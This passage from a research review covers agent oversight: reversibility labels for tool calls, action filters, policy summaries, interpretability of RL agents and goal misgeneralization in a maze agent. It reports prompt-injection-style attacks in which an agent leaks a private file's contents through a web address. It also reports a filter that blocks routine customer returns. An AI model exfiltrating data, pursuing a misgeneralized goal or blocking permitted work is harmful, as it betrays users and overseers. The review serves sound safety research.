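An email to an outsider fails the third condition once it arrives, because deleting the message would not remove what the recipient learned from it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate delivery to outsiders in the permanent class, even if the software can delete the stored message.

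Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. That label fits some emails but not others. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained a confidential list of salaries. In both cases, the correction doesn't unsend the original email and can only make the consequences more acceptable.

The distinction matters when a user changes a request halfway through. Zhai and colleagues' program looks for the earliest compensable or permanent action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates for what it can and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, close to the 3.17 for starting again and above the 2.78 for telling the agent about the change and letting it continue. The program discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps, compared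 with 11.4 for starting again.

They also propose predicting how hard a task will be to revise from the share of its tools that are harmless or whose effects can be exactly undone. This share can mislead because it counts the available tools, not how often the agent uses them. An agent with one tool for reading files and one for sending email has a share of 50%, whether it sends one email or a hundred.

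### How POLAR scores a tool call

POLAR checks each call that would change something before the agent makes it. A person first writes rules for every such tool, listing which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. When the agent proposes a call, the program searches these rules for a way back and scores each step of it:

- An exact inverse scores w, the rule writer's confidence in the rule.
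- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss).
- An action that uses something up permanently, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole way back gets the score of its weakest step. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the program blocks the call if it finds no complete way back or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855, so the program allows the booking. If the loss is 0.2 instead, the score drops to 0.76 and the program blocks the booking.

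Because the score is based on the weakest step, many reversible effects can't mask a permanent one. But the score does not add up losses, so a way back with ten small cancellation fees scores the same as one with a single fee. The program also never tests the inverse, so the score's accuracy depends on the rules.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. One of the smaller models improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks, while a much larger one fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in the shop. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are routine customer requests.

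Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one airline test, Kang and colleagues removed every rule except those for exact inverses. The airline had none of those, so the program blocked nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules. Perhaps the weaker models often made changes they shouldn't have, so refusing almost everything helped. The reward also doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented.

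### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents can use through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They classed 333 as having no effect and 115 as having permanent effects. Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, which proposed most of the ratings. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. A single reviewer who is also an author and saw the AI's suggestions can't establish which labels are right. But the 51% match rate suggests that the definitions leave much to the rater's judgment, such as whether to count notifications that a change may trigger.

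They also tried undoing actions in real software. One label did not hold in every case, and the other tests showed how much recovery depends on the circumstances:

- In Git, which keeps track of versions of files, undoing a commit normally restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a merge of two versions, the same undo brought back the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. The label R1, exactly undoable, was therefore too generous for that case.
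- In some cases, creating a database table and then deleting it left behind an extra internal table. This fitted the tool's label, R2, which allows for small leftovers.
- Closing a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box was undoable in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a more elaborate editor, the text was gone in all three. Closing a tab already had the label R3, hard to recover from, but no single label fits all of these results.

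Restoring an earlier state exactly can also be a mistake if someone else has made changes in the meantime. In the file tests, an agent edited a file, a second person changed it, and the program then restored the saved copy. This brought back the original file exactly but erased the second person's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, which worked when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file alone.

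A label for a single action can also miss harm that comes from a sequence. Reading a private file or opening a web page changes nothing, but an agent that has read the file can send its contents to an outsider in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had tried to misuse an agent, and looked at 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Requiring approval for anything that writes data would have paused the agent at 18 of those actions. Also requiring approval for web access once the agent had read data would have paused it at all 29.

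Both rules required many approvals over 1,209 harmless runs, about 1,900 in all, and the second required only nine more than the first. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, the second rule would have interrupted 651 at least once.

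## Do people judge an agent better after seeing its critical decisions?

An agent that stops for approval in most of its successful runs saves its user little work. People could intervene less often if they knew beforehand which situations the agent handles well. One way to teach them this is to show them the agent's critical decisions. Researchers have tested this mostly with paid online participants and simple games, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers asked people to judge.

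### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues describe how a supervisor could use a list of the agent's critical states. The supervisor can ignore situations where the choice of action makes little difference. If the choice matters and the agent has shown the right action in a similar state, the supervisor can leave the agent alone. But if the choice matters and the list has no similar state, the agent may not have learned that it matters, and the supervisor should take over.

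Their first study tested whether people draw these conclusions, using hand-made sets of critical states for Pong. One set was correct, and the others left out a critical state, included a state that was not critical, or showed the paddle moving the wrong way. Another group saw no states and read only that the agent wins 95% of the time. The 72 participants, divided among six groups, then looked at six positions and said whether they would take control.

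People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set. A missing or spurious critical state had no significant effect on these ratings. Both kinds of error made people somewhat more inclined to take control, but with about a dozen people per group this may have been chance (p = 0.11). The weak reaction to missing states is a problem because a missing state should prompt a supervisor to take over. Even among people who saw the correct set, almost half would have taken control in a position much like one they had just watched the agent handle correctly.

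The main study used two policies for steering a car on a simulated highway, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. Each of the 60 participants judged both policies after seeing, for each policy, ten critical states, its actions in random states, or a one-minute recording. To avoid showing nearly identical critical states, the researchers sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten groups of similar ones and used the most critical state from each group.

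Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also trusted the better policy more, but not significantly. They agreed significantly more with the better policy about which states were critical. Two of the ten states from the worse policy were spurious, which may have shown participants that it was worse.

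Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. This is an improvement wherever the policy would have acted correctly, but the worse policy fails in at least two of the seven critical scenes. The main statistical test combined all seven. The study therefore shows that people could tell these two policies apart, but not that they would have taken over at the right moments.

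### Choosing the better agent

Many later studies use a simpler test, in which people judge which of two agents is better. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, 40 people chose between agents after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play.

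The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with opening clips. For example, if people chose correctly half the time after random clips, they would choose correctly about 70% of the time after HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one. People had trouble telling the two weakest agents apart with any summary, while random clips were enough to tell the weakest from the strongest. Opening clips misled people when they compared the weakest and strongest agents, apparently because the strongest took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips for all three pairs, with an overall odds ratio of 3.1.

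If both agents are good, their separate reels may look alike, because the agents will probably rate the same states as important and act the same way in them. Amitai and Amir therefore tested summaries of disagreements, which show both agents on one screen at moments when their choices lead to states of very different value.

In one study, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the others averaged 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw clips of the two disagreeing picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS reels. Some who saw the reels thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it leaping back and forth between logs. Each average came from only ten games, so it is less certain which of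 the two weaker agents was better.

In a second study, 45 people judged driving style instead of skill, for example which of two cars put more weight on keeping its distance. For one pair of agents, people did significantly better with summaries of disagreements than with HIGHLIGHTS, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS reel for one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, they did worse on one question with summaries of disagreements, though not significantly. In some of those clips, one car had an empty lane and drove fast, so it seemed less careful about its distance than it was. With only five clips, either method can give a false impression by chance.

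### Identifying an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people what an agent prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. They used reward decomposition, which learns a separate action value for each kind of reward. A bar chart can then show how much each kind contributes to an action's total value. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly sampled ones, with or without these charts.

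The bars helped people in both a driving task (127 participants) and Pac-Man (159 participants). Without them, HIGHLIGHTS was better than random sampling only in Pac-Man. With them, choosing states with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random made no significant difference overall.

HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when an agent's priorities were close, as with a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged this agent's priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars on states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars on random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. But the margins of error for the 55% and 44% figures overlap.

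The bars had an advantage in this test because they come close to giving the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. People with bars also saw still images while the others saw video, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

Reward bars can reveal errors that hardly show in an agent's behavior. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports that only eight of 124 participants noticed the agent's "paranoia" about attacking its own units, and all eight had seen reward bars. But about half of all participants had seen the bars, so most of those who saw them missed the error.

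### Predicting behavior in new situations

A person deciding whether to use an agent may need to know how it will act in places it never reached in training. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room maze. The agent usually failed when it started in a different room.

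Each participant watched ten videos of the agent. One group saw random runs from the training room, and another saw runs from the same room that contained the states where the policy's entropy was lowest. A third group saw counterfactual trajectories, in which a separate exploration policy moved the agent to another part of the maze and the agent continued from there. Participants then did one of two tasks. Some saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behavior from three videos, while others predicted whether it would succeed from a given position.

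| Videos shown | Picked the real behavior | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |

People who watched the counterfactual videos did significantly better in the first task but not in the second. Even in the first, they did only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing, and each group had just ten people. The other two groups did much worse than guessing. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeds, and people who had watched only successful runs probably chose it.

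This is not strong evidence against selecting critical states in particular. None of the runs from the training room reached the room used in the test, so no way of choosing clips from them could have shown the agent failing there. Frost and colleagues also wrote the counterfactual method's exploration policy by hand, and it could reach every part of the maze, an advantage the method would lack in a harder task.

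### What a highlight reel leaves out

A high value spread doesn't show how often a situation comes up or how often the agent gets it right. Suppose an agent in the one-way-door task goes through the door by mistake on 2% of its visits to the junction. Every visit has the same importance, so a reel of five visits has a 90% chance of showing only correct choices. If the reel includes one mistake, a viewer may conclude that the agent goes wrong a fifth of the time. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also convey how likely each situation is, so that people don't give single events too much or too little weight.

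A reel also relies heavily on the viewer, who has to know the task well and work out from a few examples which other states the agent would treat as critical. Huang and colleagues call this the main drawback of their approach. They suggest predicting how people will generalize from the examples and then showing extra states to correct their mistakes.

People are also poor judges of how much they have learned from a summary. In the first Pac-Man experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but it made them no more confident than random clips did. Summaries of disagreements improved people's choices in Frogger without raising their confidence or satisfaction. A summary that people like or feel sure about may therefore not help them, so researchers also need to test whether their answers are correct.

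### More varied clips

One remedy is to make the clips more diverse, as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does. It helped people tell the two weakest Pac-Man agents apart, raising the odds of a correct choice to 4.2 times those with the original algorithm, but made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Participants often explained their choice by noting that a ghost caught the weaker agent in its summary, so the more diverse clips had included a useful failure.

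*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) proposed choosing clips by other properties, such as how often a situation comes up, how consistently the agent acts in it, and whether its value is a local high or low point. The study compared 11 kinds of summary in Frogger, using answers from 77 people. One of the three agents was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious, and it reached level 2.0. The third had such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never crossed and stayed on level 1.

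Participants rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table shows how far their relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual results. Zero is a perfect match, and 1 is the largest possible difference.

| Clips shown | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
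| Common and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistent actions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistent actions | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Consistent and inconsistent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| High points | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Low points | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| High and low points | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a low point to a high point | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Combining common and rare situations avoided the large errors that each produced alone, and combining high and low points also worked well. But adding inconsistent actions to consistent ones did not help, and showing one clip of every type was among the worst options. Sequeira and Gervasio think seeing so many kinds of moments may have confused people. A single sequence of at most 80 steps did about as well as the better combinations, and people were most confident after watching it. None of the 11 summaries used value spread,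 so we can't tell from the study whether any of them is better than HIGHLIGHTS.

Sequeira and Gervasio also asked where each agent needed practice, and no summary led to accurate answers for the agent that never crossed the river. This is partly because they scored the answers by assuming that an agent needs practice where it dies, and an agent that never enters the river can't die there. Participants who chose the river would therefore have made the answers look less accurate, even though Sequeira and Gervasio write that this agent's greatest difficulty was jumping onto the logs in the river.

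### Written summaries

A written summary could spare viewers from finding the pattern themselves. *From Actions to Words* argues that selected demonstrations give little insight into an agent's overall strategy. In an earlier version of this work, Admoni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model much weaker than today's best, summarize an agent's behavior from written descriptions of what the agent observed and did over 50 episodes.

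In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better than a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video for understanding the agent. However, everyone had first watched a two-minute video of the agent, so only the text was a new format for them.

Participants also had to match a summary to one of three agents. One went efficiently for its goal, one could see only nearby cells, and one acted at random. People did better than guessing with either kind of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any agent. For the agent with limited sight, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

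Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had no access to the agent's policy or value estimates, so the reasons it gave were guesses based on behavior. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched the agents and checked the summaries point by point. They judged about 82% of the content correct, with partly correct points counted as half. All six rejected the claim that an agent often checked for walls in its path and in the cells beside it.

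## Does an agent that acts well at critical decisions understand the task?

Someone who watches an agent handle its critical decisions well may conclude that it understands the task. Huang and colleagues raised but did not answer the harder question of whether people should trust an agent that performs very well in training but treats the wrong states as critical. For instance, the agent might consider it urgent to slow down when the car in front is still far away.

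One suspicion is that an agent can act well at critical decisions without understanding the task. If its critical states make no sense, there are probably situations outside its training that it can't handle. The opposing view is that the value estimates used to identify critical states are a by-product of training. The agent may not use them when it acts, or may use only their order, so they can be wrong without harming its behavior.

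The one-way-door task gives some support to both views. The agent that overestimates the door's value as 9 still plays perfectly. But if the left exit closes briefly and will reopen by the time the agent has walked to the corridor and back, the best action is to go back, which is worth 8.1. If the agent follows its estimates, it will go through the door and lose 4.5. If it has a separate policy network that chooses actions without looking up the estimates, it might go back anyway. Even then, the estimates are not purely a by-product, because methods such as soft actor-critic use them to train the policy.

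There is little evidence for the hunch. Huang and colleagues' driving policy with spurious critical states also failed in some simple traffic scenes, but its shorter training could explain both faults. A better test would be to train many agents to the same score, rate each agent's critical states, and count its failures in new situations.

The evidence for the opposing view is no stronger. The agents trained by Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues kept earning high rewards after their estimates had stopped marking the gap between the cliffs as critical. But they earned those rewards in the maze where they had trained, so the result provides little evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

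### Four things to keep apart

Part of the difficulty is that "the agent knows what matters" can refer to several different facts:

| Fact | What it might look like in Pong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What matters in the task | A late move misses the ball and loses the point | Measure the loss under the best possible play |
| What the agent's values mark as important | The value spread rises as the ball approaches | Read the value estimates |
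| What the agent's behavior is sensitive to | The agent moves differently if the opponent's paddle moves | Change one thing on the screen and watch the agent |
| What the agent represents | The network's activity encodes where the ball will arrive | Decode the activity, then alter it |

An agent can act well and still misjudge which situations are important. The Pong agent that Grushin and colleagues tested won almost every point but gave low scores to some important situations. A policy can also behave well without any knowledge of its own. With a reversibility filter, even a policy that proposed random actions kept a pole balanced. All the knowledge was in the filter, so whether the agent understood anything depends on whether the filter counts as part of it.

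### Following the wrong paddle

The computer-controlled opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the height of its paddle is a good clue to the height of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that agents learn to use this clue to position their own paddles.

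Researchers have tested agents on two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual, and in the other, called LazyEnemy, it stays still while the ball travels toward the agent. Neither version should be harder for a player who watches the ball. But when the opponent was hidden, a neural-network agent that had scored highly in the normal game failed to catch the ball. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* reports that agents with perfect scores in the normal game also did worse against the lazy opponent.

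Measures of critical decisions identify when an action matters but not what the agent bases it on, so they would not reveal whether an agent watches the ball or the opponent. In either case, the agent loses the point if it moves at random just before the ball arrives, so the same moments are critical.

Poor play on an altered screen is not conclusive by itself, because a neural network may fail on any unfamiliar image. LazyEnemy is a fairer test because every object on the screen is familiar, though the combination of a distant ball and a motionless opponent is still new. Delfosse and colleagues had more direct evidence from agents they call SCoBots, which extract the positions of objects, compute relations such as the distance between two paddles, and choose actions with a decision tree that people can read. Removing the relation between the paddles from the inputs corrected the SCoBot's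 reliance on the opponent, which makes it likely, though not certain, that the neural network relied on the opponent too.

Independent work supports this. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that agents learned more robust play when they trained against an opponent whose behavior changed. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle is a reliable guide, so an agent has no reason to avoid using it as a shortcut.

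### What saliency maps can support

The importance maps for Delfosse and colleagues' neural-network agents also looked reassuring. An importance map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One can be made by blurring each region in turn and recording how much the output changes. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would think the agent was attending to everything relevant.

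In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but researchers had checked only three of these with further experiments.

They then tested some explanations themselves by changing the state of a game. In Breakout, agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should light up too. The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original pattern.

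In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, while the maps stayed almost the same. The maps were a useful hint that the agent depended on the score, which should be irrelevant to where it moves, but they could not show which changes would do the most harm. They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by experiment.

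### Making the game easier

An agent may fail in a harder game only because the game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made games easier or changed them in ways that should hardly matter. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts.

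About 130 people and several kinds of agent played 15 such games. People did better in the altered version of 13 of the games. The most robust neural-network agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other neural-network agents did worse. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image performed well after color changes, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance.

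The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. People also had 15 minutes with each altered game and could learn as they played, while the agents could not. But selection doesn't fully explain the agents' drop in performance, because they all also did significantly worse over a broader set of about 30 variations. On that broader set, IMPALA still scored above the human benchmark on average, so a large drop does not always mean that an agent can no longer play.

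### Changing the right action

LazyEnemy changes a clue but leaves the right action the same. It can expose an agent that relies on the clue, but not one that has memorized a sequence of moves, because those moves may still work. A stronger test also changes the situation so that a different action becomes right, and checks whether the agent switches to it.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, automated part of this process. They wanted to detect causal confusion, in which an agent relies on something that usually accompanies the real reason for an action. Their example is a medical system that learns to send patients with arm pain to emergency care because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack. It then does the same for a patient with a minor arm injury. Their method works as follows:

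1. Find the states whose value is higher than that of every state the agent can reach in one step. These often come just before a large reward.
2. Train a set of comparison policies, each of which can see only some of the features that describe a state.
3. In each state from step 1, change one feature at a time. Keep only the changes that produce a state the agent has seen at most once.
4. Run the agent and the comparison policies for a few steps from each altered state. If the agent does much worse than one of them, report possible causal confusion.

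The comparison in step 4 rules out changes that simply make the task impossible, because then every policy would fail.

Step 1's definition of a critical state differs from the one based on value spread. In the one-way-door task, it would select both the junction and the back room, where the choice makes no difference, because the episode ends after either exit.

Gajcin and Dusparic first tested the method on a taxi that has to deliver a passenger. They added a passenger description that normally matched the destination, and scrambled the destination during training so that the agent had to rely on the description. The method examined 16 states and flagged four, one for each place where the taxi should drop the passenger off. In a second task, an agent learned to follow the car ahead and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged the case where the light was red but the car ahead drove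 on.

The traffic task shows why a feature can't simply be labeled good or bad. The agent has to watch the car ahead to avoid hitting it, but should ignore that car's movements when deciding whether to stop at a red light.

After the researchers retrained both agents to use the suggested features, the method flagged nothing. But the retraining for the traffic task also included cars that ran red lights, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers had also deliberately made both original agents confused, which makes the confusion easier to detect than when nobody knows what to look for. They tried only three or four sets of features per task, and a person had to work out where the agent should use each set.

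### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Even a thorough test of behavior covers only the situations someone thought to try. Researchers can learn more by looking inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a Sokoban-playing agent that had no built-in model of the game. They asked whether it had nevertheless learned to plan, which they define as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using the result to guide its behavior.

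Researchers guessed that a planning agent would track two things for every square on the board: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict each answer from weighted sums of the network's activity. For each square, a probe was given only 32 numbers from one layer. On new levels, these probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

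The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these paths from both ends and sometimes replaced a route that would not work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as we would expect if the agent used the time to improve its plan. In some unusual levels, walls appeared or disappeared during play, and the decoded plan changed to suit the new layout.

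A network can contain information that it does not use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random patterns of similar strength:

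| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results show that the decoded information affects the agent's behavior over many steps, but they are slightly weaker evidence that it works as a plan. The researchers added the "never" patterns again at every step, so the patterns might simply have repelled the agent from the short route. Random patterns also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, which suggests that disturbing those squares is sometimes enough. However, the decoded plan in the examples also changed along the rest of the route, which is evidence against this explanation. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans also comes mainly from examples.

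The method depends on researchers guessing the right concepts to look for and on the network encoding them simply, so a failed probe would not prove that the agent has no plan. The two concepts describe where the agent and the boxes will go, not how bad a wrong push would be or whether the agent could undo it. An agent could therefore plan every push correctly without representing any of them as critical. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network and another game, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

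### Susceptibilities

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies a network's weights instead of its activity. The method examines how the set of good weights near the trained ones would shift if the training changed slightly. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied the same method to small language models.

It starts from the regret, the difference between the best possible average return and the agent's own. The program samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favoring those with low regret. From these samples it estimates how much regret comes from varying one component of the network, such as a single layer. The susceptibility is the rate at which this quantity changes as one starting state s becomes more common in training:

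χ_C(s) = (1/nβ) × ∂E_h[O_C]/∂h, at h = 0

Here O_C is the extra regret from varying only component C, E_h is the average over nearby weights, and h is the share of episodes moved to state s. n and β set how strongly the sampling favors low regret. The program can estimate the susceptibility from the samples without retraining the agent. A large susceptibility suggests that the component plays a large part in how the agent handles states like s. Susceptibility measures the effect of changing how often training episodes begin in a state, whereas true criticality measures the effect of changing the agent's actions there.

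The test task was a grid of 11 by 11 cells in which a mouse looks for cheese. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent typically learned in three phases:

1. It moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way.
3. It took a shortest path to the cheese from every position.

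This fits an earlier prediction that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) made that prediction and proved a result about how learning trades off simplicity against regret.

In the first phase, susceptibilities already distinguished starting states where the mouse could reach the cheese from most others. Elliott and colleagues call this separation a latent geometric "understanding". A simpler explanation is that small changes to the weights affect the reward mainly in states where the agent sometimes finds the cheese, so these states would stand out even if the network represented nothing about the cheese.

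A few other states also stood out, with the cheese one cell from the corner and the mouse against the wall on the other side of it. Removing these states from training reduced the share of runs that reached the third phase from 91.4% to 67.0%, while removing the mirror-image states at the opposite corner reduced it only to 89.0%. The measure had therefore found states that matter for learning. They probably matter because a mouse waiting in the corner needs only one unusual step to find the cheese. The mirror-image states don't include such near misses, so the control does not show that susceptibilities are better than a search for near misses at finding useful states.

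At the start of the third phase, when the agent's behavior was already nearly perfect, susceptibilities divided the starting states into two groups, roughly those the agent had handled correctly in the second phase and those it had just learned. Over the rest of training, the groups began to merge, although the policy hardly changed. An agent could therefore keep changing internally after its behavior had settled, and two agents with the same behavior could have different internals.

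To check whether these groups were meaningful, the researchers trained agents with the cheese always in a random place. In 80 of 101 runs, one or two directions from the cheese, which varied between runs, stood out early in the third phase. The researchers then gradually altered the network's activity to resemble what it would be if the cheese were on the other side of the mouse. In 76% of the runs they could test, when they made this change in one of the later layers, the agent was harder to turn away from the cheese in the directions that had stood out.

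By the end of training, only two of 97 runs had such directions by the same criterion, but the differences in resistance remained. Similar susceptibilities therefore do not show that a network handles two situations in the same way. Agents that had skipped the second phase showed a larger difference in resistance between the directions this phase should have favored and the others, which contradicts the idea that the easy group was left over from that phase.

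The method also rests on assumptions that are hard to check. The theory treats training as a form of Bayesian inference over policies, while real training adjusts the weights step by step. It requires the best policies to get the highest possible reward every time, which excludes most tasks that involve chance. In the small grid, the researchers could calculate regret exactly and consider every starting state, but in a large task they would have to estimate regret from many simulated episodes.

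*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) tested susceptibilities on 38,019 finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it, and whose true algorithms could be inspected. Susceptibilities grouped together the machines that send accepted and rejected strings through entirely separate states. This supports using susceptibilities to detect how an algorithm is organized, though a finite automaton is far simpler than a trained neural network.

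## What does a choice between two goals reveal about an agent?

An agent can understand how a task works and still pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. People usually try to identify an agent's goal by watching what it does, but most of its decisions don't reveal its goal, because different goals often call for the same action.

### When a choice is evidence

Suppose an observer of the one-way-door task doesn't know whether the agent wants the left exit or the back room, and considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that the agent takes the right action for its goal 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. Each action the observer sees then changes the odds:

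new odds = old odds × P(action | left exit) / P(action | back room)

| What the agent does | Probability if it wants the left exit | Probability if it wants the back room | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: forward | 90% | 90% | × 1 |
| Junction: left exit | 90% | 5% | × 18 |
| Junction: right, through the door | 5% | 90% | ÷ 18 |
| Junction: back | 5% | 5% | × 1 |

Walking forward in the corridor doesn't change the probability that the agent's goal is the left exit, however often the agent does it, but choosing the left exit once raises that probability from 50% to about 95%. The informative choices are those in decision states, where the right action depends on the goal, whether the stakes are high or low.

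This calculation compares only the explanations on the observer's list. An agent with a habit of turning left would also take the left exit 90% of the time, so the observer can't tell the habit from the goal, however often the agent repeats the choice. The observer would have to test the agent in a mirror image of the junction, where the habit and the goal lead to different actions.

### The maze agent's decision square

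Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had required the same actions, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward.

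*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studies another of these networks. The network was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares, then tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together, and the square where they separate is the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and reaching the cheese is weak evidence of which goal the agent is pursuing.

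The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right block, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In the remaining 28.6%, it went either to the corner or to neither place.

### Which distances predicted the choice

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the layout of a maze whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would is right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

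- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

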